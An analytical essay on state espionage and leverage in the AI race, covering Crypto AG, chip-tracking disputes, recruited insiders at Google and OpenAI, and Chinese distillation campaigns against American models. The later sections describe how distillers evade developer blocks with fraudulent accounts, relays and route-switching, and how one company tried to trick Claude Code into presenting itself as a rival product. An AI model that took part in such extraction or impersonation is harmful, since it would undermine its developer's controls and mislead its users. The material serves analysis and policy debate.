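One of the best-documented cases of a state secretly controlling a supplier is Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to more than 120 governments. In 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly bought the company through a foundation in Liechtenstein. They had it sell weakened machines to many of its customers so that American and German codebreakers could read the messages. The BND sold its share in the early 1990s, and the CIA remained an owner until 2018. The Washington Post, Germany's ZDF and Switzerland's SRF revealed the story in February 2020, using internal CIA and BND histories.

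The access gained through Crypto AG was a great help to American negotiators. During the Camp David talks of 1978, the NSA read Egyptian President Anwar Sadat's messages to Cairo. While Iran held American hostages in 1979–81, President Carter kept asking the NSA how Iran's leaders were reacting to his proposals. The NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, later recalled that the agency could answer about 85% of the time. A negotiator who knows what the other side will accept can offer no more than that. Both sets of talks produced agreements, but neither Egypt nor Iran was giving in to a threat about its cipher machines, so Crypto AG isn't a case of successful coercion. The intercepts may well have improved the terms the United States got, though nobody can say by how much.

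In the model, a was close to zero, and the CIA needed to keep it there. Any threat based on the machines would have led customers to stop using them. Even using the intelligence too openly was dangerous. In 1986 President Reagan described the evidence of Libyan responsibility for a bombing in West Berlin in enough detail to suggest that the United States could read Libya's messages. Iran had the same machines and grew suspicious. In 1992 it arrested Hans Bühler, a Crypto AG salesman who knew nothing of the CIA's role, and held him for nine months. Several other governments suspended or cancelled their contracts after the affair became public, but Iran started buying from the company again almost at once, according to the CIA's history.

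### The H20 dispute and the chip trackers

Chips can, at least in theory, give their maker's government more direct leverage. If an American company could locate or disable its chips after selling them, Washington could threaten the Chinese developers that train models on them. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the H20. Nvidia had designed this chip to comply with American export limits, and had received permission to resume selling it in China about two weeks earlier. Tang (2025) reported in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops* that the regulator cited unnamed American AI experts who supposedly said Nvidia's technology for tracking and remotely disabling chips was mature. The regulator also pointed to American lawmakers' calls for tracking features. That May, two members of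 Congress had introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require high-end chips to include mechanisms for detecting smuggling.

Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoors that would give anyone remote access or control. A few days later it argued publicly that nobody should build kill switches into chips, because hackers could find them too. The evidence favours Nvidia, though its denial alone is weak evidence, since Crypto AG's managers would have said the same. A proposal to require a feature in future chips tends to suggest that present ones lack it. The regulator also identified no circuit or code in the H20 that would do what it alleged. Beijing had another motive for the accusation, since it wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips.

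Two weeks after the summons, Reuters reported that American authorities had secretly put location trackers in some shipments of AI chips that they thought smugglers might divert to China. It cited unnamed people with direct knowledge of the practice. Investigators had hidden some trackers in packaging and others inside Dell and Super Micro servers that contained Nvidia or AMD chips. The report made Chinese suspicions look less far-fetched, but it does not support the claim about the H20. A location tracker can help prove where a shipment went, but it cannot switch off a chip. The authorities also reportedly chose shipments at high risk of illegal diversion, whereas Nvidia could sell the H20 in China legally.

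Neither affair produced a known concession. The trackers were used to build criminal cases, not to make demands, and they worked only as long as smugglers did not know to look for them. Chinese officials urged companies not to buy the H20, and Nvidia told suppliers to pause production in August. Belief in hidden American control, whether sincere or not, moved China further from depending on American chips. In the model's inequality, the target can only comply or refuse, but a target with time can also reduce D by changing suppliers.

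Open leverage worked much better in the same year. In October 2025 Beijing announced sweeping export controls on rare earths, metals that many electronics manufacturers need. Within weeks, Washington suspended for a year a rule that extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and Beijing suspended its new controls in return. Everyone knew who was applying the pressure, and each government could check that the other had kept to the deal. But China's leverage was also unusually strong because it dominates rare-earth processing. Hidden access to a few networks would have put less pressure on Washington, even if Beijing had admitted to it.

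### Speed, intensity and control

Hidden access may also prove less useful than its owner expected. Hackers have to find a weakness in a system that somebody else designed and then take control of it without the victim noticing. Maschmeyer argues in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021) that this work forces a trade-off between speed (the time from the start of the operation to its effect), intensity (how severe the effect is and how many targets it reaches), and control over the system and what happens to it. Improving one tends to worsen the other two. Hackers who hurry learn less about the system and make more mistakes, while those who spread to more machines are more likely to be caught and to hit unintended targets.

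Maschmeyer tested the argument on Russian operations against Ukraine, where Russia's skilled hackers and knowledge of local systems should have made success easier. Four of these operations show the pattern.

| Operation | Duration | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage of the election commission's computers, 2014 | 3 months | Officials restored the systems within 20 hours and the election went ahead |
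| First attack on the power grid, 2015 | 19 months | Operators restored power within 6 hours |
| Second attack on the power grid, 2016 | 31 months | Operators restored power within 75 minutes |
| NotPetya, a data-destroying program, 2017 | 6 months | Lasting damage on a huge scale, much of it to unintended victims |

Maschmeyer rates the strategic value of the first three operations as negligible. NotPetya did far more damage, but it spread to companies around the world, including some in Russia. The 2016 attack took the longest to prepare and caused the shortest blackout, so more preparation evidently does not guarantee a better result.

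Maschmeyer's three variables correspond roughly to parts of the coercion model. Intensity determines D. Control affects s, because a coercer who cannot stop the damage cannot promise to stop it. NotPetya had an enormous D, but nobody could have stopped it in return for a concession. Speed determines whether the threat is ready when the coercer needs it. This is a bigger problem in frontier AI, because American and Chinese models are only months apart. A government that started trying to get into a rival's data centre only after hearing about an alarming training run might need two years. By then the run would be over and the developer would probably have replaced much of the hardware. The same delay would make it harder to threaten to destroy a rival's AI project.

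A state can get around the speed problem by doing the slow work early and holding the access in reserve, as Volt Typhoon seems to have done. It must then keep the access hidden for years, because a victim that discovers an intruder can cancel the stolen credentials and remove the malware, as Maschmeyer explained in Lawfare. A coercer therefore has to reveal enough to be believed, but not so much that the target can remove the intruder. Access to hundreds of networks makes this easier, because Washington can know that China is inside American infrastructure without knowing every place to look.

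Healey (2022) thinks the theory underrates cyber operations and leaves out several factors that affect how useful they are. The evidence is certainly narrow, since it comes from one conflict in which one group of hackers carried out most of the operations. Maschmeyer (2022) agreed that states can use cyber operations for many purposes, but replied that they work less well the more important and urgent the goal is. The American military seems to face the same trade-off. According to a later article in War on the Rocks, US Cyber Command favours control and intensity, so operations that could help in a crisis if they were ready within hours take weeks or months. *Sand in the gears* (Rovner, Cormac and Maschmeyer, 2025), a study of sabotage more generally, concludes that sabotage achieves little alone and works best in support of other tools, such as an invasion.

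AI may weaken the trade-off. Ferren and colleagues write that AI tools can now find and exploit software flaws faster than defenders can patch them, which would shorten one of the slowest stages of an operation. The same tools can also help defenders fix software on a large scale. Faster hacking would do less to improve an intruder's control over the effects, because an intruder who finds a flaw quickly still has to learn how a power grid will respond when part of it is switched off.

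## Recruited insiders and targeted executives

A foreign intelligence service that recruits an employee with access to a file avoids most of the work of hacking in to get it, which can take months. The employee can also explain what the file means, pass on what managers say in conversation, and warn the service when the company tightens its security. But employees are less predictable than malware. They can refuse, report the approach, change sides, or later testify in court.

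### How a service recruits someone

Recruitment usually goes in stages. An intelligence service first *spots* people who have access to something it wants. Someone then *approaches* them, often posing as a headhunter, consultant or academic. The first requests are for *small favours* that pay well for the effort, such as a talk or a short paper on public material. The person becomes *dependent*, either because they get used to the money or because they have hidden it from an employer and now fear exposure. The service then begins *tasking* them, asking for particular documents or information. A target can reach the later stages without knowing that a government is involved.

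Professional networking sites have made potential recruits easy to find, since people use them to publish their employer, their skills and sometimes their wish for a new job. Allied governments warned about recruitment through these sites in a bulletin in June 2026. The head of MI5, Ken McCallum, said in October 2023 that Chinese agents had approached more than 20,000 people in Britain online, though most of these approaches presumably did not lead to recruitment.

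Jun Wei Yeo, a Singaporean who pleaded guilty in Washington in 2020 to acting as an illegal agent of China, described how he found and recruited his targets. He advertised jobs at a fake consulting company and received more than 400 CVs, about 90% of them from American military and government staff with security clearances. He passed the interesting ones to Chinese intelligence. His handlers told him to find out whether a target was unhappy at work or short of money. He then paid some targets to write reports, which he told them were for clients in Asia.

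The same trick should work well on AI researchers. Their published papers show what they work on, and they get so many real job offers that a fake one would not stand out.

American officers seem to use similar methods. In August 2023 China's MSS accused a man called Zeng, who worked for a Chinese military manufacturer, of spying for the CIA. In the ministry's account, an American embassy official in Rome befriended Zeng over dinners and trips to the opera until Zeng relied on him emotionally. The official then told Zeng that he worked for the CIA, and offered money and help moving Zeng's family to the United States. The ministry published no evidence that outsiders could check. But the CIA openly seeks Chinese sources, and in May 2025 it released two videos in Mandarin that invited Chinese officials to get in touch.

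### Yanjun Xu

The evidence about Yanjun Xu, an officer in the MSS's Jiangsu provincial branch, is much better because an American court tried him. Xu targeted an engineer at GE Aviation who worked on composite parts for jet engines. In March 2017 an official at a university in Nanjing contacted the engineer through LinkedIn and invited him to give a talk. The engineer went that summer without clearing the talk with GE. Xu met him there under a false name, posing as a member of a provincial science association, and paid him $3,500. The talk was a small favour, but the engineer now had something to hide from his employer.

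The FBI found out about the trip and confronted the engineer that November, and he agreed to cooperate. Xu did not know this when he asked the engineer in January 2018 for information on system specifications and design. With GE's approval, the engineer sent a two-page document with a warning that its contents were proprietary. Xu then asked for a list of the files on the engineer's work computer, apparently to choose from it, and arranged to meet him in Europe to copy the data. Belgian police arrested Xu when he arrived for the meeting on 1 April 2018.

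Belgium extradited him that October. A jury in Ohio convicted him in November 2021 of attempting and conspiring to commit economic espionage and steal trade secrets, and a judge sentenced him to 20 years. In November 2024 the United States returned him to China in a prisoner exchange. The Chinese government had called the case a fabrication.

This case can be compared with the AI cases by asking what someone took or tried to take, who stood to benefit, and who directed it. Prosecutors could answer all three questions about Xu. He asked for jet-engine technology that China's aircraft industry wanted, and he was the intelligence officer giving the instructions. The jury could also see some of his own records, because he had backed up his phone to an online account that the FBI searched. Prosecutors rarely get this kind of evidence, and they had it here only because the engineer cooperated and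 Xu travelled to a country that would extradite him.

### Linwei Ding

The case of Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer who joined Google in 2019, includes no intelligence officer. According to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026), the trial evidence showed that he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. Prosecutors said in the indictment that he pasted text from Google's files into a note-taking app on his work laptop and turned the notes into PDFs, which helped him avoid immediate detection.

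Prosecutors counted 105 of the documents as trade secrets. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* reported that these documents covered how Google designs specialised chips and organises them into supercomputers that train large language models. The stolen material was closer to a method than to model weights.

Ding was the most obvious beneficiary. A Chinese start-up was courting him when the copying began, and in 2023, while still at Google, he founded a company, Shanghai Zhisuan. He told investors he was one of ten people in the world who could replicate Google's AI supercomputing technology. IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026) reported that MiraclePlus, a Beijing venture capital firm, gave the company seed money in return for a stake. When the FBI arrested him in March 2024, the US attorney in San Francisco said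 Ding had been working "to enrich himself and two companies" in China, according to the Justice Department.

In February 2025 prosecutors tied the case to the Chinese state by adding charges of economic espionage. Their evidence included Ding's application in late 2023 to a talent programme sponsored by Shanghai's city government, in which he wrote that he planned to help China reach an international level in computing power. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

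Prosecutors did not need to show that anyone in China had directed Ding. American law defines economic espionage as stealing a trade secret while intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government, or a body or person acting for one. A volunteer who has never met an official can commit this crime. FDD's *Justice Department Marks First Successful Prosecution of Chinese AI-Related Economic Espionage* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank, went further and described the theft as "on behalf of the Chinese government", although the jury had not been asked to decide whether it was.

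Even the weaker claim failed on 20 August, when Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven espionage convictions. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported that he found insufficient evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit China's government, but upheld the seven convictions for theft. A judge reviewing a guilty verdict must read the evidence in the way most favourable to the prosecution, and may acquit only if no reasonable jury could have convicted. The ruling was therefore a serious defeat for the government's theory, although it does not prove that Ding had no such intention. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", which sounds unlike Xu's careful planning.

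Each theft conviction carried up to ten years in prison. Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year less one day in prison, two years of supervised release, a $2,500 fine and nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller (2026), *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reported in October that Ding is appealing against his conviction. Prosecutors can also appeal against an acquittal of this kind, because an appeal court could restore the jury's verdict without a second trial.

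On 19 October the State Department imposed sanctions on Shanghai Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three investment entities connected to it. The Treasury's listing, reproduced in Mr. Sanctions' *October 19, 2026* (2026), blocks the property of one of the MiraclePlus funds and bars nearly all transactions with it except importing goods. Beijing objected strongly, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

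These sanctions depend on a different test from the one in the judge's ruling. The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act requires sanctions on foreigners who knowingly took part in, or benefited from, a significant theft of American trade secrets that threatens national security or the economy. It also covers some of those who supported the theft, according to the law firm King & Spalding. The government decides without a trial and does not have to show that a foreign state was involved. It had first used the law earlier in 2026, against Operation Zero, a Russian broker that bought hacking tools from a manager at an American defence contractor. The broker said it sold to the Russian government, so a state was probably the final customer, even if no official ever spoke to the manager.

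### Why a sponsor is harder to prove than a theft

Almost everything prosecutors needed to prove Ding's theft was in California. Google had records of the files and investigators could search his accounts, so they knew where the documents had gone. Google's engineers could testify that the material was secret. His lawyers could still dispute how secret it was, or tell the jury that "you can be a bad employee" without committing a crime, as Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* reported.

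Evidence of a sponsor would mostly be in an official's messages or a company's bank records in China, where the FBI cannot search. American intelligence agencies may have intercepted some of it, but to use an intercept at trial, prosecutors generally have to give the defence enough of it, or a fair substitute, to challenge it. That could expose the source, so an agency may prefer to withhold the intercept even if the case is weaker without it.

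A theft may also have no state sponsor. Chinese cities openly offer money and status to engineers who bring home useful skills. An engineer who wants the reward can steal first and apply afterwards, so the state may gain from a theft that no official requested or knew about. Rewarding people who return from abroad is also normal policy in many countries. On the scale of state involvement from tolerance to command, a talent programme might amount to support if its managers knew that an applicant's technology was stolen, but nobody has shown that the managers of Shanghai's programme knew this.

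A government can benefit from a theft without sponsoring it, and it could exploit that distinction. If officials advertise what they want and avoid asking how applicants got it, a court may never find an instruction to steal, because nobody gave one. Counterintelligence officers have good reason to worry about such a system even when they cannot prove a case against it. But the same facts would fit an ambitious engineer who exaggerated his patriotism to get a grant, and for Ding that explanation seems at least as good.

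Prosecutions can also fail when the defendant is a state-owned company. In July 2026 the Justice Department dropped a 15-year-old espionage case against related Chinese steel companies a few days into the trial, according to Law360's *DOJ Drops Trade Secrets Case Against DuPont Rival Mid-Trial*. Prosecutors had accused the companies, which belong to a state-owned group, of stealing DuPont's process for making a white pigment. Cases can collapse for many reasons, so this one is only weak evidence that state involvement is hard to prove.

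### The recording device at OpenAI

On about 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder in a USB port on the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. According to the Justice Department's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), the company worked out that someone had put it there about two days earlier, hidden in toilet paper, and that its contents were encrypted. On 9 October the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025. Prosecutors charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept oral communications, which carries a maximum sentence of five years. He has not been tried and is presumed innocent.

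Prosecutors allege that cameras recorded him near the room on several dates, although he had no permission to use it. They say he went in on 5 October and appeared to look behind the television. *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that security staff opened a bag in another room the same day and allegedly found his wallet and identity card with a second, similar recorder. Investigators also say he used his wife's chatbot account to research how to build a recorder and encrypt its memory card.

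If the allegations are true, the recorder could have captured valuable information, because executives used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments. OpenAI says nobody took model weights, source code or customer data. In a motion of 25 November, prosecutors said investigators had found dozens of recordings of meetings and conversations, some with AI-generated transcripts that Alfozan had sorted by date and content. Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026) reported that at least one recording involved representatives of a foreign government.

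It is much less clear who would have benefited. As of October, prosecutors had not said what Alfozan might have wanted with the recordings, according to ABC News' *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room* (2026). They did say he was in "frequent communication" with a member of the Saudi royal family, who repeatedly tried to recruit him to a new AI venture in Saudi Arabia. This was recruitment to a job, which is legal. Alfozan replied that he would not leave OpenAI until his shares had vested. Secret recordings could help a foreign government, but also a competitor, an investor or an ambitious employee.

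Constantin (2026), in *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US*, noted that prosecutors had not alleged that any foreign government directed Alfozan, and had given no motive. But when senior officials announced the arrest, the FBI's director, Kash Patel, called protecting American AI one of the bureau's "highest counterintelligence priorities", and the director of national intelligence spoke of "foreign threats". Although prosecutors had charged Alfozan with bugging a room, a reader who saw only these remarks might think they had charged him with spying for Saudi Arabia.

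The strongest evidence of Saudi government interest dates from after the arrest. Prosecutors say a Saudi military official bought one-way tickets for Alfozan's wife and son, who left the next day. The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offered to pay his bail, whatever the amount. Saudi Arabia has also paid bail for citizens whom nobody suspected of spying. In Oregon, its consulate paid the bail of a student accused of killing a teenager with his car, and the student disappeared in 2017 before his trial. The offer is therefore better evidence that Alfozan might flee than that he was working for the Saudi state. His lawyers say he had booked the family's flights for his paternity leave more than two weeks before the alleged bugging, and that he planned to come back.

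Magistrate Judge Alex Tse first ordered Alfozan held as a flight risk, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). On 24 November he changed his mind and set bail at $1 million. "There is no spy story that we’re talking about right now," he said, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. Alfozan's lawyers had argued that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as a Saudi agent. Prosecutors answered that their investigation was not complete, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). The next day they asked the court to put him back in custody, and the court set a hearing for 3 December, KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reported. The new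 motion again concerned whether he would flee.

An earlier case shows what evidence of Saudi direction can look like. In 2022 a jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter manager, of acting as an unregistered Saudi agent. He had accepted a luxury watch and at least $300,000 from an aide to the Saudi crown prince, and had looked up private details of accounts that criticised the royal family. The jury could match the payments with the searches. Because Saudi Arabia has recruited insiders in San Francisco before, the FBI has good reason to investigate Saudi contacts with Alfozan, but the earlier case is not evidence against him.

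### Nvidia's chief executive and Megaspeed

A service may also want to get close to an executive without recruiting them. Executives hear about plans from across the company, and some talk regularly to ministers and presidents. Someone with a good reason to keep meeting an executive can learn a lot from ordinary conversation, without the executive breaking any rule or suspecting anything.

This is roughly what unnamed American officials believe happened to Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia. On 29 October 2026 the New York Times reported that US intelligence officials had concluded that Alice Huang, the Chinese founder of the Singapore data-centre company Megaspeed, was passing information to Beijing. She is not related to Jensen Huang. The newspaper wrote that her contact with him could have given her insight into President Trump's thinking on AI, and that officials had briefed Trump about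 a year earlier, but he chose not to act. AFP's *China denies spying on Nvidia's Jensen Huang* (2026) summarised the report.

The newspaper's sources released no document, intercept or message supporting the conclusion. American prosecutors have not charged either of the Huangs or Megaspeed with spying. Trump's decision is hard to interpret. He may have doubted the intelligence, or accepted it but cared more about trade talks with China. The officials may also have wanted to keep watching.

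Nvidia replied that Jensen Huang's dealings with her were "not unusual or unexpected" and that it gives regional customers ordinary business information, none of it relevant to national security. This may well be true, but it does not fully answer the report. Nvidia doesn't normally send customers the president's views on export controls, so reviewing what it gave Megaspeed would not show whether those views came up in conversation. China's foreign ministry called the report "groundless speculation", but such a denial is weak evidence.

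Nvidia's board has opened an investigation into the spying allegations, as The Business Times' *Alleged Chinese spy at centre of Nvidia firestorm is in Beijing* (2026) reported on 12 November. Unnamed sources told the paper that Alice Huang was living in Beijing with the knowledge of security officials. China's security services would probably keep track of anyone at the centre of an international scandal, so their knowledge of her whereabouts is weak evidence of whom she worked for. Megaspeed has promised to cooperate with an American national security investigation, according to AP. Singapore's police said in October 2025 that they were looking into the company for possible breaches of local law, but that inquiry followed reports of chip smuggling, not spying.

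Only the second of the three questions has even a partial answer. Nobody has said publicly what information reached Beijing. China would gain from knowing what an American president might concede on chips. But Megaspeed was Nvidia's largest customer in South-East Asia, so its founder also had an ordinary business reason to stay close to Nvidia's chief executive. If she did pass information to Chinese officials, the published claims don't show whether she was working under orders, answering questions she felt unable to refuse, or trading gossip for favours at home.

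### Recruitment that leaves no record

No one has proved that a foreign service recruited an insider or an executive in any of these three AI cases, but that does not mean services are not trying or that they usually fail. Xu's operation became public because the FBI noticed one trip and the engineer agreed to help. If the engineer had kept quiet and Xu had stayed in China, there would have been no trial and probably no public record.

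If foreign services had recruited ten people at AI companies, and each had a 10% chance of ever appearing in a public case, there would still be about a 35% chance of seeing no cases. The 10% is invented because nobody knows the real figure. A company or the FBI may choose to keep a discovery quiet, and the FBI may lack the agents to follow up a report. Most people who turn down a strange consulting offer probably never tell anyone.

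The cases that do reach court also overrepresent careless thieves and people whom investigators already had some reason to watch, which in the United States has often meant people of Chinese origin. Almost all of these cases come from American courts. If the CIA has recruited someone at a Chinese AI developer, the public will probably hear of it only if the MSS catches that person and decides to announce it.

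## Front accounts and front companies

*Commercial cover* means posing as an ordinary customer to get something a company already sells, which a spy can do without an insider or a hacker. A front account hides who is using an online service, and a front company hides who is buying goods. Chinese AI developers have reasons to use both, because Anthropic does not sell access to its Claude models in China and American export controls restrict which AI chips Chinese companies can buy.

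### How distillation works

In distillation, a student model learns from the outputs of a teacher model. Google researchers published the original method in 2015. Suppose a teacher looks at a photo and gives a 90% chance that it shows a dog, 9% a wolf and 1% a cat. The student learns to produce the same three numbers, which tell it more than the word "dog" would. Customers of a commercial language model usually see only its text, so a developer that wants to learn from a rival's model generally works like this:

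1. Choose a skill, such as fixing faulty code, and write thousands of prompts that call for it.
2. Send the prompts to the teacher and save the answers.
3. Throw out the bad answers, for example code that fails its tests.
4. Train the student on the rest. If x is a prompt and y is the teacher's answer, training raises p(y | x), the probability that the student gives that answer to that prompt.
5. Test the student, see where it is still weak and write new prompts.

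The teacher can also score the student's work. The student writes several answers to a question, and further training on the teacher's scores makes it more likely to write the kind that scores well.

Most distillation is legitimate. Google, for example, distils its large Gemini models into the smaller, cheaper Flash versions (Toner, 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). Developers rarely mind when academics distil commercial models for research, but they object when a competitor does it to build a rival product, which their terms of service forbid.

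Stealing a model's weights, a file of perhaps several terabytes, gives the thief the whole model, while distillation yields only the teacher's answers. A distiller still needs a capable model of its own, and the chips and engineers to train it. The student improves mainly in the skills that the prompts covered. Distillation also leaves more evidence, because the prompts have to reach the teacher, usually through servers that its developer can monitor, whereas a thief can run stolen weights out of the developer's sight.

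### The first accusations

According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*, Microsoft researchers noticed in 2024 that people who appeared to be linked to DeepSeek were taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API, which lets customers' software query a model automatically. In a memo to a House committee on 12 February 2026, OpenAI said that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had reached its models through third-party routers that masked where the requests came from, the Taipei Times (2026) reported.

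Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gave a much more detailed account. It accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax and over 3.4 million to Moonshot. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

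Anthropic says data attached to the requests led to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. This evidence is fairly specific, but outsiders can't check it. Anthropic also competes with all three companies and supports export controls, which it argues in its post are more necessary because of distillation. It attributes the fewest exchanges to DeepSeek, just over 150,000, or about 1% of the total. A single research team could have sent that many for an experiment.

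In April Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, also accused "foreign entities, principally based in China" of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" in a memo to federal agencies, as quoted in PC Gamer's *White House claim that China is 'engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns'*. Some reports made the accusation stronger. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) referred to "China-backed actors", but a company based in China does not necessarily have the government's backing. A later State Department cable named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and asked American diplomats to raise the matter with other governments, according to TechRadar.

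In a June letter to lawmakers, Anthropic also accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of using more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts to generate 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes the grey market that makes such campaigns possible. Resellers register accounts in bulk, supply foreign phone numbers and fake identity documents, and pass customers' requests through relays known as "transfer stations". Their customers include professors, students, programmers and hobbyists in China, who may pay 70% to 90% less than the official price.

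Some of the resellers can charge so little partly because they also sell their customers' conversations with the models to Chinese developers as training data. A developer can therefore distil Claude without opening an account, and can say that it only bought a dataset. An intelligence service could buy the same records to learn what the customers are working on, although nobody has shown that one has.

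### The advisory of 8 September 2026

The American government's most detailed accusation is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory from the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. It says six companies have extracted billions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process, in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. Its entry for Z.AI names GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

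| Company | Period | American models | What the company took or improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | 12 versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok | Training data for R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot AI | Since at least mid-2025 | 18 entries from the same four families | Kimi K2 and K3, including coding and mathematics |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude and GPT-5 | Software engineering and customer service skills |
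| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude and Gemini | M2, including reasoning and coding |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude and GPT-5 versions | Step 4, including coding |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | Billions of tokens |

The companies allegedly spread their requests over several routes, including the developers' own APIs, cloud providers, transfer stations and intermediaries that strip out information about the customer. If a developer blocked one route, the software switched to another. Teams also shared premium subscriptions bought in bulk, and some checked the quality of the answers in case the developer was deliberately making them worse. MiniMax tried to trick Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into responding as if it were a MiniMax product.

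Some details look careless. According to the advisory, DeepSeek drew on all 12 models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in August and September 2025, months after R1. DeepSeek may have used them for later versions of V3. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, which Moonshot could have used without a fake account. These mistakes do not undermine the main accusation, which Anthropic's records also support, but they are a reason to be cautious about any single entry.

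The advisory says that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". Awareness is the second-lowest grade on the scale from tolerance to command, and "likely", which American intelligence analysts normally use for a probability of 55% to 80%, weakens the claim further. The sentence doesn't cite a report to an official, which would be evidence that the government knew about a particular operation. The agencies may mean only that officials knew the practice was common. Anthropic's and OpenAI's complaints about it were in the news by the end of February 2026.

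The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* pointed out that knowing about an activity is different from directing it. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* described distillation as "tacitly encouraged but not directed" by Beijing's leaders. Tacit encouragement goes further than awareness but falls short of support with money or tools.

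Two days after the advisory, Anthropic published evidence that makes it look less likely that a government directed the campaign. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes Anthropic's claim that DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot fed their own users' conversations into Claude, including some that contained sensitive information from "state-affiliated actors". If these actors were Chinese officials or state companies, a government directing the campaign would be unlikely to let their information reach an American company. Anthropic also said it had observed more than 151 million exchanges by Alibaba between May and July, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. This period overlaps with the period covered by the June letter, so adding the two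 counts would count some exchanges twice.

The Chinese embassy in Washington has rejected the accusations in two statements, neither of which addresses the account records. In April it called the White House's claims "pure slander". In September its spokesman, Liu Chang, described the advisory as a deliberate attack on China's AI development, and none of the six companies answered requests for comment, according to The Next Web.

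DeepSeek had given a more specific answer a year earlier, when Nature published its paper on R1. It told the journal's reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the web pages used to train the underlying model included text those models had written. Such text could explain why some Chinese models misidentify themselves. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, describes a test by researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and elsewhere in which Alibaba's Qwen-Max said that Anthropic had created it and DeepSeek-V3 named OpenAI. Because a model could also learn such answers from ordinary web pages, the test is only weak evidence of deliberate distillation.

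### How much distillation explains

The advisory calls distillation the "critical core" of the six companies' model development. Toner, who leads a research centre at Georgetown University and once sat on OpenAI's board, doubted in April that it was even the main reason Chinese developers keep up. She thinks that distillation clearly helps, but that other factors matter at least as much, including innovation by Chinese researchers and other kinds of theft.

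The agencies may have intelligence that Toner had not seen. But they argue that distillation is central because the campaigns were so large and sophisticated. The scale shows how much the companies wanted the answers, not how much the answers improved their models. A small set of well-chosen answers may do more than millions of repetitive ones. DeepSeek made its own smaller versions of R1 by training other open-weight models on about 800,000 examples. By that standard, even 150,000 good answers from Claude could be useful.

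The advisory also says that DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. The figure is incomplete, as DeepSeek's own paper said at the time that it covered only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments. However, part of DeepSeek's saving came from methods it published for using memory and chips more efficiently, which it could not have learned by imitating a rival's answers.

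Blocking distillation would be a better test. If distillation is the core of Chinese development, Chinese models should fall further behind once American developers block it effectively. Reports in November 2026 that the gap might widen to nine months fit this prediction, but they also cited export controls as a cause, so they cannot show how much of the change came from blocking distillation.

### Whether distillation is espionage

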